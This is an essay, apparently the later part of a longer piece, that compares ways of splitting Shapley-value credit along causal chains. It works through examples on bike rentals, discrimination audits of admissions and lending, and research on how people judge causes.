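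f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

An additive model can represent the squares in (2X₁ + 2X₂)² but not the product. Each feature gets 32 regardless of order, and 64 remains unexplained. Kelen and colleagues prove that order never matters in the best additive model when the features are independent. In the crime data, an additive model of age and marriage reduces the variance by 10.83%. If age enters first, marriage gets 3.25%, which is less than it explains alone, as expected when two features share information.

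For dependent features, a second theorem limits the interaction term:

W ≤ −2 cov(f₁(X₁), f₂(X₂)).

W can be positive only if the two parts of the prediction tend to move in opposite directions. Kelen and colleagues illustrate this with X₁ = 0.1A + B, X₂ = 0.1A − B and T = A, where A and B are independent and have equal variance. Each feature alone explains about 1% of the variance, but 5X₁ + 5X₂ equals T exactly, so the feature that enters second gets the other 99%. They consider the example unnatural and found nothing like it in their data. It is easier to imagine a cause whose direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, which also makes the two parts move in opposite directions.

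The restriction also changes the model being explained. Kelen and colleagues measured how much variance remained unexplained in four public data sets:

| Data set | Additive model | Unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 40.6% | 38.0% |
| Air pollution in five Chinese cities | 83.3% | 62.5% |
| Critical temperature of superconductors | 17.8% | 9.8% |
| Productivity of garment workers | 61.5% | 55.3% |

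The additive model explains almost as much as the unrestricted model about crime, but less than half as much about air pollution. Grouping features reduces this loss, because the model can then combine features freely within each group. However, an analyst explaining a model already in use cannot replace it with an additive one, even if the loss would be small.

A classifier usually converts a sum into a probability through an S-shaped curve, so even an additive model contains interactions on the probability scale. Kelen and colleagues recommend explaining the log-odds, which is the sum before this conversion. Frye and colleagues used probabilities in their census experiment, so some of the credit they moved between features may have come from interactions.

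The largest test used 19.3 million records from a mobile telephone network, with download speed as the target. Kelen and colleagues sorted the 78 features into ten groups, such as spectrum, cell load and interference, and experts drew the causal graph. It permits 1,134 orderings, which pass through only 62 different sets of groups, so 62 models were enough. (Fitting a new model for each set has its own risk. In a simulation by van de Wiel and colleagues, refitted models failed to pass on a quadratic effect correctly.)

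The features reduced the variance from 93.35 to 41.28. The additive version left only 2.80 of this reduction, or about 5%, to interactions, but the credit for some groups of features changed considerably. It fell from 4.08 to 3.15 for the load of neighbouring cells and from 1.59 to 0.84 for the network's dimensioning.

Kelen and colleagues take the small overall difference as a sign that the causal order is correct and that there are no hidden common causes. This does not follow, because both versions use the same graph and comparing them measures only interactions. A linear chain has no interactions, but an analyst can still draw its arrow in the wrong direction.

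### Credit for independent noise

Another possible repair is to give credit to independent sources of variation instead of the features themselves. The paper on intrinsic causal contributions does this with *structural equations*, which write each feature as a function of its causes and its own noise term. If one train is late because it waited for another, its intrinsic contribution to later delays is only the delay it added itself.

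The paper divides the uncertainty about an outcome, but the same substitution works for a single prediction. In the linear chain,

X₁ = N₁,

X₂ = αN₁ + N₂,

f = (β₁ + αβ₂)N₁ + β₂N₂.

The noise terms are independent and the model adds their effects, so every ordering gives the same result. N₁ gets (β₁ + αβ₂)x₁, and N₂ gets β₂(x₂ − αx₁). Full reassignment gives the same values, −800 and +480 for the original midwinter day, but this method keeps every ordering. It also removes the later feature's advantage in the example with X₂ = X₁ + 2Y, where X₁ and Y now get 64 each.

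For XOR at ε = 0, the result depends on the structural equation for X₂:

| Structural equation for X₂ | Credit for X₁ | Credit for X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| X₂ is a fair coin | −¼ | −¼ |
| X₂ is X₁, flipped if a fair coin lands heads | 0 | −½ |

With the second equation, the prediction is 1 exactly when the coin has flipped X₁, so it depends only on the noise in X₂. Both equations make all four pairs equally likely, so we can't tell them apart from observational data, however much we have. An experiment wouldn't help either, because X₂ is 0 half of the time under both equations, whatever value someone gives X₁. The equations differ only in whether X₂ would have been different in this case if X₁ had been different.

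*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* acknowledges the problem with a similar pair of equations and defends the dependence with an example from encryption. A program combines each bit of a text with a bit of a random secret key by XOR. If the key is unknown, the encrypted version shows no statistical relation to the text, but the text has obviously contributed to it. This defence also explains the second row of the table, because a model that applies XOR to a text and its encrypted version recovers the key, which entered through the encrypted version.

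This works when someone knows the mechanism, but we can rarely learn it from ordinary data sets. A common solution is to assume that noise is added to a function of the causes. The noise is then the difference between a feature's value and its expected value, which we can estimate from data. The assumption is plausible for temperature, but it doesn't apply directly to binary features.

The two equations also show that "a link of zero strength" is ambiguous. A link can be weak because it seldom operates, or because its effects cancel out on average, as in the second equation, where X₂ responds to X₁ in every case. Suppose X₂ copies X₁ with probability ε and is otherwise a fresh coin flip, which produces exactly the data that Heskes and colleagues used. At ε = 0.1, averaging over the noise values that fit the input (0, 0), the noise terms of X₁ and X₂ get about −0.20 and −0.25. If a biased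 coin instead decides whether X₂ equals X₁ or its opposite, with the same observable data, they get 0 and −0.45. So noise attribution approaches the equal split as a rarely active link disappears, but it reproduces full reassignment when the link is always active and its effects cancel.

### A reversed arrow

Suppose season causes temperature but the analyst draws the arrow the other way. Take the version of the midwinter example in which the model also uses season directly (β₁ = 100) and the expected season given the temperature is γx₂, with γ = 0.05. The attributions for season and temperature are

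| Method | Correct arrow | Reversed arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Full reassignment | −900, +480 | −80, −340 |
| Equal split | −500, +80 | −90, −330 |
| Marginal values | −100, −320 | −100, −320 |

The reversed arrow takes away season's indirect effect and gives temperature a small one through season. If w is the weight on the ordering that the analyst believes to be causes-first, the error in each attribution has the size

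w × |αβ₂x₁ + γβ₁x₂|.

This is 820 rentals for full reassignment and 410 for the equal split. In the linear chain, symmetric values are exactly half as sensitive to a misspecified model, though Heskes and colleagues describe them as much less sensitive. If robustness were the only criterion, marginal values would be preferable, because they use no graph and so errors in the graph cannot affect them.

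With XOR, which method is more stable depends on the strength of the link. Reversing the arrow changes each attribution by (1 − ε)/2 under full reassignment and by ε/2 under the equal split, so the equal split is more stable when ε is below ½ and less stable when it is above.

An analyst can sometimes infer the direction of an arrow from data. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, generated 3,000 random linear models with eight features and a target, and recovered the causal graphs with DirectLiNGAM, an algorithm that relies on non-Gaussian noise. Approximating the features with a Gaussian distribution, as Heskes and colleagues did for the bike data, discards the information that this algorithm needs. Martin and Haufe also assume no hidden common causes.

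### A hidden common cause

In the sleep example, the model predicted that a person would sleep 18 minutes less than average. People of that body weight typically have 8 extra interruptions per hour, and the model subtracts 3 minutes of sleep for each. If a genetic predisposition explains the whole correlation between body weight and apnoea, body weight should get zero. An analyst who draws an arrow from body weight to apnoea would instead give it −24 minutes under full reassignment and −12 under the equal split. The error is again proportional to w.

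The opposite mistake produces an equally large error. If body weight causes the 8 interruptions but the analyst attributes them to a hidden factor, both methods assign zero to body weight instead of −24 or −12.

Often both explanations are partly true. Suppose that 5 of the 8 interruptions are an effect of body weight and 3 come from the predisposition:

| Method | Correct credit for weight and apnoea | Credit if the analyst draws only an arrow |
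|---|---|---|
| Full reassignment | −15, −3 | −24, +6 |
| Equal split | −7.5, −10.5 | −12, −6 |

Full reassignment even gives apnoea's credit the wrong sign, as if this person's apnoea added to their predicted sleep. The causal chain graphs of Heskes and colleagues cannot represent this case. In the software by Jullum and colleagues, the user can put body weight before apnoea, which counts all 8 interruptions as an effect of body weight, or put both features in one confounded group, which counts none of them. The correct number is between 0 and 8, and observational data on these two features are not enough to determine it.

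### Features that are effects of the target

A model can also predict a cause from its effects, as when a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. Martin and Haufe describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both the carbohydrates in the breakfast and diabetes itself raise blood glucose:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise.

Diabetes is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. Among patients with the same glucose level, those who ate a larger breakfast are less likely to have diabetes, because the breakfast already explains the high reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast negative credit, as if it protected against diabetes.

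The best model for these data is linear in the log-odds. It adds 0.4 for each unit of glucose and subtracts 0.16 for each gram of carbohydrates at breakfast. Each gram also raises glucose by 0.4 units, which adds 0.16 to the log-odds. Breakfast is therefore a cause with glucose as its mediator, and its direct and indirect effects cancel. If a patient eats 50 grams more than average and has the glucose level expected after that breakfast, the predicted log-odds are the same as for an average patient. Full reassignment gives both features zero, the equal split gives breakfast −4 and glucose +4, and marginal values give −8 and +8.

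Martin and Haufe consider the negative credit for breakfast false because breakfast on its own carries no information about diabetes. By this standard, the credit should be fully reassigned rather than split equally. But the model subtracts points for carbohydrates, and someone checking how it corrects the glucose reading would want to see that.

One criticism of full reassignment is that it treats two similar chains inconsistently. If X influences the target Y through M, X enters first and gets credit. If Y influences X through M, M enters first because it is a cause of X. X adds nothing once M is known, so it gets zero credit, even though it may be a good indicator of Y.

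However, the equal split gives the same zero, because the best model for the second chain uses only M, and setting X changes neither M nor the prediction. Zero is correct if the question is what causes the model's prediction. It is misleading only if someone wants to know how informative X is about the target, which neither split is designed to measure.

Martin and Haufe's own method, cc-Shapley, does measure it. When it evaluates a feature X, it observes X but sets the other features in the coalition S by intervention:

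contribution of X = E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

Setting glucose cuts its connection to both breakfast and diabetes, so it can no longer create a false association between them. Breakfast gets zero credit, and glucose gets positive credit when it is high. In the chain from Y through M to X, X also gets credit because the average includes the case in which no other feature is set. cc-Shapley treats X differently from the features in S, so the contributions generally don't add up to the prediction minus the average, as efficiency requires, and the method can't be used to determine how to divide an indirect effect. It also requires the causal graph and two fitted models for each combination of feature and coalition.

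When several features are effects of the target, the target is a hidden common cause of those features. In a second example by Martin and Haufe, a model predicts diabetes from current glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index. Diabetes raises both current glucose and average blood sugar, but a graph of the features alone leaves it out. An analyst who explains the correlation between these two measurements by drawing an arrow from one to the other will credit the first with an indirect effect that is partly or wholly due to diabetes.

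## What the choice does to a discrimination audit

A college can admit far more men than women without looking at anyone's gender, if more women apply to the departments that reject most applicants. Gender is then a cause and department is a mediator. People disagree about whether the resulting gap is discrimination, and an auditor who uses Shapley values takes a side by choosing which orderings of the variables to average over.

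### Permitted mediators

Frye and colleagues borrow their definition of unfairness from a 2017 paper by Kilbertus and colleagues. A *resolving variable* is a mediator through which the protected attribute may legitimately influence the decision. *Unresolved discrimination* is any influence of the attribute that does not pass through a resolving variable. If department choice is a resolving variable, the gap it creates does not count as unresolved discrimination by the college.

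Frye and colleagues measure what remains by putting the resolving variables before the protected attribute, a variant of the proximate weighting. Gender then gets credit only for what it adds once the department is known.

The test used two artificial data sets inspired by the 1973 controversy over admissions at Berkeley. Half of the applicants are women. 80% of the women and 20% of the men apply to the more competitive department, and test scores have the same distribution for both genders. In the "fair" data set, admission depends only on department, test score and chance, and the college admits 62% of men and 38% of women. In the "unfair" data set, a referral also improves an applicant's chances. Two thirds of men and one third of women have one, and the college admits 64% of men and 36% of women. The data do not record referrals, so an auditor sees two colleges with almost the same gap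 between men's and women's admission rates.

Frye and colleagues trained a small neural network on each data set, and both networks were about 73% accurate. Requiring department to come before gender leaves three of the six orderings of gender, department and test score. When they used only these orderings and the conditional value function, gender's average value vanished for the fair data but not for the unfair data.

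(The admission formulas in the paper's appendix seem to have the departments the wrong way round. As printed, they would make women the more successful applicants. Swapping the departments gives 62% and 38% for the fair data, as reported, and 66% and 34% for the unfair data, which is close.)

### Four values for one applicant

The formulas, with the departments swapped, also show what an auditor would learn from each split. Consider a woman who applied to the more competitive department, and leave out the test score to keep the arithmetic short. An accurate model gives her a 30% chance of admission in the fair data and 27% in the unfair data, against an average of 50% in both. Gender's share of the difference, in percentage points, is

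| Method | Fair data | Unfair data |
|---|---|---|
| Gender first (full reassignment) | −12 | −16 |
| Equal split, causal value function | −6 | −11 |
| Department first, causal value function | 0 | −6 |
| Department first, conditional value function | 0 | −2 |

Full reassignment gives the total influence of gender. Every woman gets −12, which is the women's admission rate of 38% minus the average of 50%. Every man gets +12, and the difference of 24 points is the raw gap between the genders. An auditor who wants only this number can compare two averages and doesn't need Shapley values. The large value for sex in the Census data is also a total influence.

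Putting the department first gives gender a value of zero in the fair data, because gender adds no information once the department is known. In the unfair data, the more competitive department admits 27% of women and 38.5% of men. The causal value function compares the woman with an even mix of men and women, so her gender gets half of this difference, or about −6 percentage points.

The conditional value function gives only −2, because it compares her with the people who actually apply to that department, and four fifths of them are women. The linear model shows how large this reduction is in general. With w = 0, the attribute gets β₁(x₁ − γx₂), which averages

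β₁x₁(1 − αγ)

over everyone with the same x₁. In a linear model, αγ is the squared correlation between attribute and mediator. The correlation between gender and department is 0.6, so on average the conditional version reports 64% of the direct effect. The conditional version can therefore show whether there is a direct effect, but it understates the size, and a strong correlation could make a large effect look negligible.

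The equal split gives gender −6 in the fair data, all of it due to department choice. In the unfair data, the direct effect of gender is also −6. An auditor who sees only a −6 for gender cannot tell whether the college ignores gender or disadvantages women within each department.

The college could also improve its figure by recording an extra step between gender and department, as in the example of season and day length. If gender affects department choice only through school subjects, adding a column for those subjects would change gender's figure from −6 to −4.

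### The best defence of the equal split

Suppose the auditor thinks a court is equally likely to accept or reject department choice as a resolving variable. The college is held responsible for the direct effect if the court accepts it and for the total effect if the court rejects it. The expected value is halfway between the two, which is also the result of splitting the indirect effect equally.

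I think this is the best argument for using the Shapley value in an audit, but it depends on even odds on the court's ruling and a single mediator. An auditor who thinks the court will probably accept department choice should use a weight below one half. With several mediators in a row, weighting the orderings equally no longer corresponds to even odds on one ruling. The average is also of little help to the college in deciding what to change, because a ban on referrals would not affect department choice.

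Heskes and colleagues also divide each value into a direct and an indirect part, which provides a second defence. For the woman in the unfair data, the −11 is about −6 direct and −5 indirect. Publishing both parts removes the ambiguity, since the direct part would be zero in the fair data. However, full reassignment with the causal value function allows the same division and gives −6 and −10, so the auditor has the whole indirect effect instead of half of it.

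The equal split has an advantage over an undivided total when effects cancel. If the college compensated women for the effect of department choice by adding 12 points to their chances relative to the average, full reassignment would give gender zero, as if it had no influence on admissions. The equal split would give +6, which is at least a reason for the auditor to look further.

### Why the department comes before gender

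A conference reviewer objected that the admissions experiment in Frye and colleagues' paper treats department choice as if it were a cause of gender, whereas the Census experiment puts sex first. The meta-reviewer also complained that Frye and colleagues had not explained when to use each order.

The two experiments have different purposes. An auditor who puts department first is making a judgement about fairness, not stating a belief about causes. The auditor still needs causal knowledge to decide which features are mediators, but cannot tell from the causal graph which of them are permitted.

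Frye and colleagues require only that resolving variables come before protected attributes. This is not enough if the data contain a mediator that the auditor does not accept. Suppose the college starts recording referrals. An accurate model would use them and ignore gender, so gender would add nothing in any ordering where it comes after the referral. Of the three orderings of gender, department and referral that put department before gender, only one puts gender before the referral. Gender would therefore keep a third of its credit, though the college treats women exactly as before. To measure all unresolved discrimination, the auditor should put the permitted mediators first, then the protected attribute, then the other mediators.

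Another reviewer asked whether existing methods could distinguish the fair model from the unfair one. Marginal Shapley values can, because an accurate model of the fair data does not use gender. But they would also give gender a value of zero in the unfair data if the college recorded referrals. The orderings are more useful when referrals are recorded than in the experiment Frye and colleagues ran.

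The later feature's advantage in interactions, which Kelen and colleagues criticise, seems right in an audit meant to find out what a model does with gender. If the model penalises women in only one department, gender and department interact, and gender gets the credit when it enters last.

More seriously, the way Frye and colleagues average their values can hide discrimination. As in the Census experiment, a feature gets credit for raising the predicted probability of each person's *actual* outcome. Suppose a department receives equal numbers of men and women and admits 30% of each, but a model predicts 40% for men and 20% for women. Learning that an applicant is a woman lowers the prediction from 30% to 20%. This improves the prediction for the 70% of women whom the department rejects and worsens it for the 30% whom it admits, an average gain of 4 points. Men have an average loss of 4 points.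 Gender's average value is therefore zero, even though the model discriminates.

The average can therefore reveal discrimination in the recorded decisions but miss discrimination that the model adds. An auditor of the model should average the contributions to the predicted chance of admission separately for men and women.

### A hidden cause of the mediator and the decision

Putting the mediator first can also make a fair process look discriminatory. Suppose loan officers score applicants on income and job security and pay no attention to sex. They judge job security in an interview and don't write it down. People with secure jobs also tend to earn more. In an invented example, with A = 1 for men and −1 for women,

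income = 4A + job security + other influences,

score = income + job security.

Income is in thousands of dollars relative to the average. Job security and the other influences are independent of sex and of each other, average zero and vary equally. An analyst who has only sex and income can estimate job security from the part of income that sex does not explain. Half of that part is job security on average, so the best prediction is

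score = income + ½(income − 4A) = 1.5 × income − 2A.

The model adds 2 points for women and subtracts 2 for men. This is not because the officers favour women. A woman who earns as much as a man has done so despite the lower average for her sex, so she is more likely to have a secure job. For a woman, the splits give sex the following credit:

| Method | Credit from the model | Correct credit for the officers' scoring |
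|---|---|---|
| Full reassignment | −4 | −4 |
| Equal split | −1 | −2 |
| Income first | +2 | 0 |

The error is 2(1 − w), where w is again the weight on putting the cause first. Full reassignment avoids it, because men and women have the right average scores whatever the model does with job security. If a hidden factor raised income but lowered the score, the error would have the opposite sign, and the audit would suggest discrimination against women.

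The causal value function does not solve the problem, since all the numbers in the table already use it. Although it changes how the analyst fills in missing inputs, the model itself has learned to use sex here. The +2 describes the model correctly, but it is not evidence about the officers. A lender that replaced its officers with this model would start to treat men and women with the same income differently.

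The causal value function does help if job security is one of the recorded features. The best model then ignores sex. Under the conditional value function, learning that a high earner is a woman still raises her expected job security, so sex gets credit whenever it enters before job security. Under the causal value function, setting income and sex leaves job security at its average, so sex gets zero credit. The admissions data avoid the problem because no unrecorded factor influences both department choice and admission, but this is unlikely to be true of real applicants.

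### Race and mortgage denials

*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) compares SHAP with mediation analysis on 89,465 mortgage applications from New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0% of the Black applicants and 9.5% of the white ones. The mediators are debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio, income and credit score. On a sample of 30,000 applications, the mediation analysis attributes 1.9 percentage points of the gap to a direct effect of race and 6.1 to the mediators. The debt-to-income ratio alone accounts for 2.4 points. SHAP attributes only 0.8 points to race, and Rajamanickam concludes that SHAP cannot reveal the structural inequality behind most of the gap.

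If the effects add up and the mediators do not influence each other, full reassignment would attribute about 8 points of the gap to race, the equal split 4.9 and mediators-first weighting 1.9. Rajamanickam equates the direct effect with disparate treatment, which American credit law forbids outright, and the indirect effect with disparate impact, which a lender can defend as a business necessity. The equal split's 4.9 points would correspond to neither disparate treatment nor disparate impact.

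SHAP still assigns the 6.1 points to some feature, because efficiency requires the Shapley values to add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. In a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of the debt ratio is β(x − average), so its average differs between Black and white applicants by exactly the effect that passes through the debt ratio. If the causal assumptions hold, an auditor can find the indirect effect by comparing the mediators' average Shapley values between the groups.

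The 0.8 and the 1.9 are hard to compare because Rajamanickam does not name the SHAP variant or explain how the 0.8 summarises the individual values. The choice of summary matters a great deal because only 7.5% of applicants are Black. Suppose the classifier adds the same number of points, d, to every Black applicant's predicted risk of denial. The marginal value of race is then 0.925d for Black applicants and −0.075d for white ones. If 0.8 is the average for Black applicants, d is about 0.9. If it is the average absolute value over all applicants, a common summary of SHAP values, d is about 5.7. So the classifier's direct use of race could be about half the mediation estimate or about three times that estimate.

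The mediation estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 3.6, which includes 0.8. Both numbers come from models that Rajamanickam fitted to the lenders' decisions, not from models the lenders used.

Another difficulty is that the proof doesn't seem to support Rajamanickam's claim that the method allows for unrecorded influences on both applicants' finances and lenders' decisions, such as inherited wealth and neighbourhood disinvestment. The proof assumes that applicants with certain finances are denied at the same rate as everyone of their race in similar neighbourhoods would be if given those finances. That fails when a hidden factor affects both finances and denial, as job security did in the loan example. So, unlike Rajamanickam, I would not treat the 1.9 as a lower bound on direct discrimination.

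The credit scores are also a questionable mediator, because they are partly derived from the loan decisions they are supposed to explain. The data do not contain scores, so Rajamanickam estimates them from the interest rate if a loan was approved and from the stated reasons for denial if it was rejected.

### Other audits from 2026

Neither full reassignment nor symmetric causal values seem to have become common in fairness audits. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) use ordinary symmetric Shapley values both to define unfairness between groups and to divide it among features. On the Census Income data, they find that age, working hours and marital status generate gender unfairness. An auditor who used this result would still have to decide whether working hours and marital status, which Frye and colleagues treated as effects of sex, are permitted mediators.

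*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test called CONDOR. It removes what the task-relevant features explain from both a ranking and a protected attribute, then checks whether the two are still related. This is close to what Frye and colleagues measure by putting department before gender, but it doesn't require Shapley values. Hidden causes like job security can distort its result in the same way if the ranking comes from people who know more than the auditor.

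Another test in Ferrara's thesis does use Shapley values. A classifier predicts the protected attribute from the explanations of a model's decisions, and if it does better than chance, the auditor concludes that the model treats the groups differently. This can detect a model that penalises a group through one feature and compensates it through another, so that the average predictions are equal. But it would also flag the fair admissions data. Marginal values give the department −20 or +20 points, depending on where the person applied, and guessing "woman" for every −20 and "man" for every +20 would be right 80% of the time. With full reassignment, the department's value would be −8 or +31 for women and +8 or −31 for men, so the classifier could identify every applicant's gender from that value alone.

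## Which split matches human judgements of causes

An auditor can choose the split that fits a legal question, but most readers of an explanation only want to know why the model made its prediction. For these readers, Heskes and colleagues try to match the way people ordinarily judge causes. They appeal to norm theory, to an idea that they trace to the philosopher David Lewis, and to research on how people credit the events in a sequence.

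### What counts as normal

Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in their 1986 norm theory that people explain an event by contrasting it with a more normal alternative, and that the context determines what is normal. A Shapley value also compares a feature's actual value with a reference distribution. Heskes and colleagues use this parallel to argue against marginal Shapley values, which give nearly the same explanation for the October and December days in their example.

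This is a good objection to marginal values, but it hardly supports the equal split. Someone who calls the invented midwinter day mild for January is comparing it with −10, as full reassignment does, while someone who calls it cold is comparing it with the yearly average. Both remarks are consistent with norm theory, but neither speaker averages the two norms to get −5, as the equal split does.

A small test by Kahneman and Miller also gives some evidence against averaging. Segura reports that they showed people the letters "xf" and asked them to change one quickly. People tended to keep the first letter and change the second. Full reassignment likewise evaluates the later feature with the earlier one already in place. This evidence is weak, though, because the letters have no causal relation.

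People's idea of what is normal also includes rules. *The good, the bad, and the timely* (Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment by Knobe and Fraser about a receptionist's pens. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are not, but both usually do. One morning, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later there are none left. Participants blamed the shortage more on the professor, although the two acts were equally typical and contributed equally to it. Shapley values calculated from these frequencies would give the two the same credit under either split.

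### Scenarios are not orderings

The second appeal treats the orderings as the scenarios people consider when they judge causes. In Lewis's theory of causation, however, we consider whether the effect would have occurred without the cause, which changes what happened and not the order in which we set the facts. Someone thinking about a cold January day can imagine a warmer one without imagining that the temperature came before the date. If people mostly imagine likely scenarios, they will seldom think of a freezing day in July, a scenario that the equal split includes. Full reassignment also covers many scenarios, because v(S) averages over possible values of the missing features even when there is only one ordering.

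### Credit for changing the odds

The third appeal favours the other side. Spellman (1997), in *Crediting Causality*, proposed that people judge each event by how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already occurred. They then assign causality according to the relative contributions. For event i, the contribution is

P(outcome | events up to and including i) − P(outcome | events before i).

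This is a feature's contribution in the order in which the events happened. Full reassignment uses the same formula if the model predicts the probability of the outcome, the causal order is complete, and there are no hidden common causes.

Heskes and colleagues cite Spellman for the claim that people tend to credit the root cause. But under her hypothesis, people give the root cause the most credit only if it changes the probability of the outcome the most. By this rule, season is the main cause on the midwinter day (season −800, temperature +480), and temperature is the main cause on the early autumn day (season −80, temperature −240).

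Spellman tested the hypothesis in four experiments with college students. Earlier studies had suggested that people consider the first event most causal when each event brings about the next, and the last event most causal when the events are independent. She found that changes in probability affected judgements in both kinds of sequence. A row of ten dominoes is a sequence of the first kind, because once the first tile falls, the rest will almost certainly follow. Full reassignment gives the first tile all the credit, while equal weights give each tile a tenth.

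The order in which students learned about the events also affected their judgements. The average over orderings could therefore describe a group of readers who learn the facts in different orders, but it would not describe any one reader, who learns them in a single order. Modelling how readers learn facts also requires the conditional value function rather than the causal one.

### Three athletes

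*When contributions make a difference* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) tested equal weights more directly. In the study, 41 people rated the credit or blame of each athlete in 32 teams of three, using a separate scale from 0 to 10 for each athlete. The athletes performed one after another, knew the earlier scores and could each earn up to 10 points. A team needed 15 points to qualify for the Olympics.

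Suppose all three athletes score 9. If every whole score from 0 to 10 is equally likely beforehand, the team's chance of qualifying is 53% at the start, 83% after the first athlete and 100% after the second. In percentage points, the athletes receive

| Orderings | First athlete | Second athlete | Third athlete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the actual one | 29.2 | 17.4 | 0 |
| All six, equally weighted | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 |

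When three athletes had identical scores and the first two had already secured the win, participants gave the third 2.8 points less credit than the other two on average. When the result was still open before the third performed, the difference was 0.7. Participants therefore violated the symmetry axiom, which requires equal credit for equal scores.

They did not follow the actual order strictly either. Even when the result was already certain, they gave the third athlete more credit for a high score than for a low one. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that people also ask whether a contribution would have made a difference if things had gone somewhat differently. This resembles adding a feature to several coalitions instead of just one, and it supports averaging better than Lewis's theory does.

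The second experiment makes it harder to apply either result to a model. Participants discounted the last athlete's performance only if the athlete knew the result was already certain. Such an athlete may have had no reason to try hard. Season and temperature have no equivalent of effort, so people may judge them differently.

Gerstenberg and Lagnado also mention a case where neither split matches people's judgements. Someone swallows a deadly poison but dies in a car crash before it takes effect. Mandel found in 2003 that people name the crash as the cause of death. If either event alone makes death certain, Spellman's formula gives the poison all the credit, and equal weights give each event half. People seem to care which process actually killed the victim, and a value function that records only the probability of death omits this.

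### When people prefer the first cause

Several experiments suggest that people give more weight to first causes. In *Relative importance of prior and immediate events*, 170 undergraduates judged how much the team members who began solving a problem contributed to the result, and how much those who finished it did. Another 206 rated the causes of four life events. Both groups considered the earlier causes more important. The second group's preference depended on causal order rather than order in time, and it appeared only in some situations.

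Even infants seem to distinguish causal sequences from merely temporal ones. *Infants' Perception of Causal Chains* reports that 15-month-olds treat the first of two actions as the primary cause of an outcome if it causes the second action, but treat the second as the primary cause if the two are independent. Adults who answered a questionnaire about the same events responded similarly.

But the kind of cause matters too. Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, found that people tend to prefer the nearest cause in a chain of physical events, but trace the outcome back to the first cause if it is a human action. Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, found that people rate intentional actions as more causal than unintentional actions or physical events. Overall, their participants also rated later events higher than earlier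 ones.

These results complicate another claim by Heskes and colleagues, who say that ignoring root causes such as genetic markers is quite different from how people attribute causes. A gene is not a human action, so in the tumour example people might well name the stage of the disease, which is the nearer physical cause.

The preference for human actions is also a problem for probability-based accounts. *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains* (McClure, Hilton and Sutton, 2007) reports four experiments on chains that ended in harm, such as a forest fire. Changes in probability generally failed to predict the preference. How much people thought society could control a cause explained it better. If lightning and arson raised the predicted risk of a fire equally and had the same place in the causal order, any Shapley method would give them the same credit, but people would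 probably consider arson the better explanation.

People's judgements of a distant cause also depend on how reliably it produces the effect. In two experiments from *Explanations in Causal Chains*, people watched A cause B and B cause C in a single specimen of an unfamiliar kind. By default, they judged A to be crucial for C. When they learned that C did not depend on A in other specimens of the same kind, they gave A less importance. This finding does not favour either split, because both can reflect it if the data include the other specimens. A less reliable link makes α smaller and so reduces the indirect effect.

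When the first event only creates an opportunity for the second, people may treat it as a background condition. In an example by Reuter and colleagues, a man lights a fire in a forest and a gust of wind then spreads the smoke. People name the later event as the cause when both events in such a chain are physical, but they count both as causes when both are human actions. This is perhaps the closest these studies come to an equal split, though people can call both actions causes without giving each half the credit. Creating an opportunity is also different from having an effect that a mediator passes on.

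Reuter and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,022 people. In the story, a computer sends an empty email whenever two employees are logged in at the same time. If Alice logs in first and Zoe later, participants tend to name Zoe as the cause. This preference nearly disappears if only Alice was breaking a rule. Neither login has any effect without the other, so adding them in order of time gives Zoe all the credit, while weighting both orders equally splits it between them. People seem to favour the later feature in an interaction, as causes-first orderings do, although Kelen and colleagues criticise the orderings for this.

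### Naming a cause and dividing a number

Most of this research is about *causal selection*, which Quillien and Lucas (2023) describe as the ability to mentally foreground one of an event's many causes. For example, a crash at an intersection would not have happened if nobody had invented the car, but people name the driver who ran the red light as the cause. A Shapley explanation has to give every feature a number, and we can infer little about those numbers from the one cause people name.

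The bike example shows why. The third day in the table is a new one, a midwinter day 12 degrees colder than the yearly average, with a prediction of 960 rentals below average:

| Day | Full reassignment: season, temperature | Equal split: season, temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Midwinter, 4 degrees below average | −800, +480 | −400, +80 |
| Early autumn, 4 degrees below average | −80, −240 | −40, −280 |
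| Midwinter, 12 degrees below average | −800, −160 | −400, −560 |

On the first two days, the splits agree on which feature has the larger number, so whether people name season or temperature doesn't help us choose between the splits. The splits disagree only on the third day. On that day, season has the larger number for any weight above 0.6 on the cause-first ordering, so someone who names season need not believe that it deserves the whole indirect effect.

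Many studies ask people to rate several causes instead of choosing one, but the ratings usually don't have to add up to a fixed total. In Gerstenberg and Lagnado's experiment, participants could move each athlete's slider independently. *Causes, Enablers and the Law* reports, from three experiments on wrongful outcomes, that people assign more blame in total when more actors are involved. Shapley values can't do this because efficiency fixes their total. A person not bound by efficiency could give season −800 for making the day cold and temperature −320 for being cold, without feeling that one number must reduce the other. Shapley Flow gives the same totals for the links leaving each feature.

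Attributions can also have opposite signs, as on the first midwinter day, and a scale that runs from no blame to high blame cannot represent the +480. And the participants in these studies judged events in the world, often harmful ones, whereas a Shapley explanation concerns a model's output.

### What a user study would have to ask

Heskes and colleagues say that user studies should confirm how well causal Shapley values meet the needs of practitioners. The experiments on causal chains cannot replace such a study, because their participants did not have to read or use attributions.

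A useful study could start by describing the 12-degree day, without any Shapley values, and asking people to divide the shortfall of 960 rentals between season and temperature, with negative numbers allowed. Only half of the participants would have to make their numbers add up to −960. The other half's answers would show whether people divide a fixed sum when they don't have to.

The researchers could show another group the same day with day length added as a step between season and temperature. Season's share should then shrink from −400 to −267 if people average over orderings, but stay at −800 under full reassignment. The researchers could also replace season with a deliberate act, such as a manager's decision to remove bikes from the city centre, to test whether people then give the first cause more credit. Neither split predicts this increase if the numbers stay the same.

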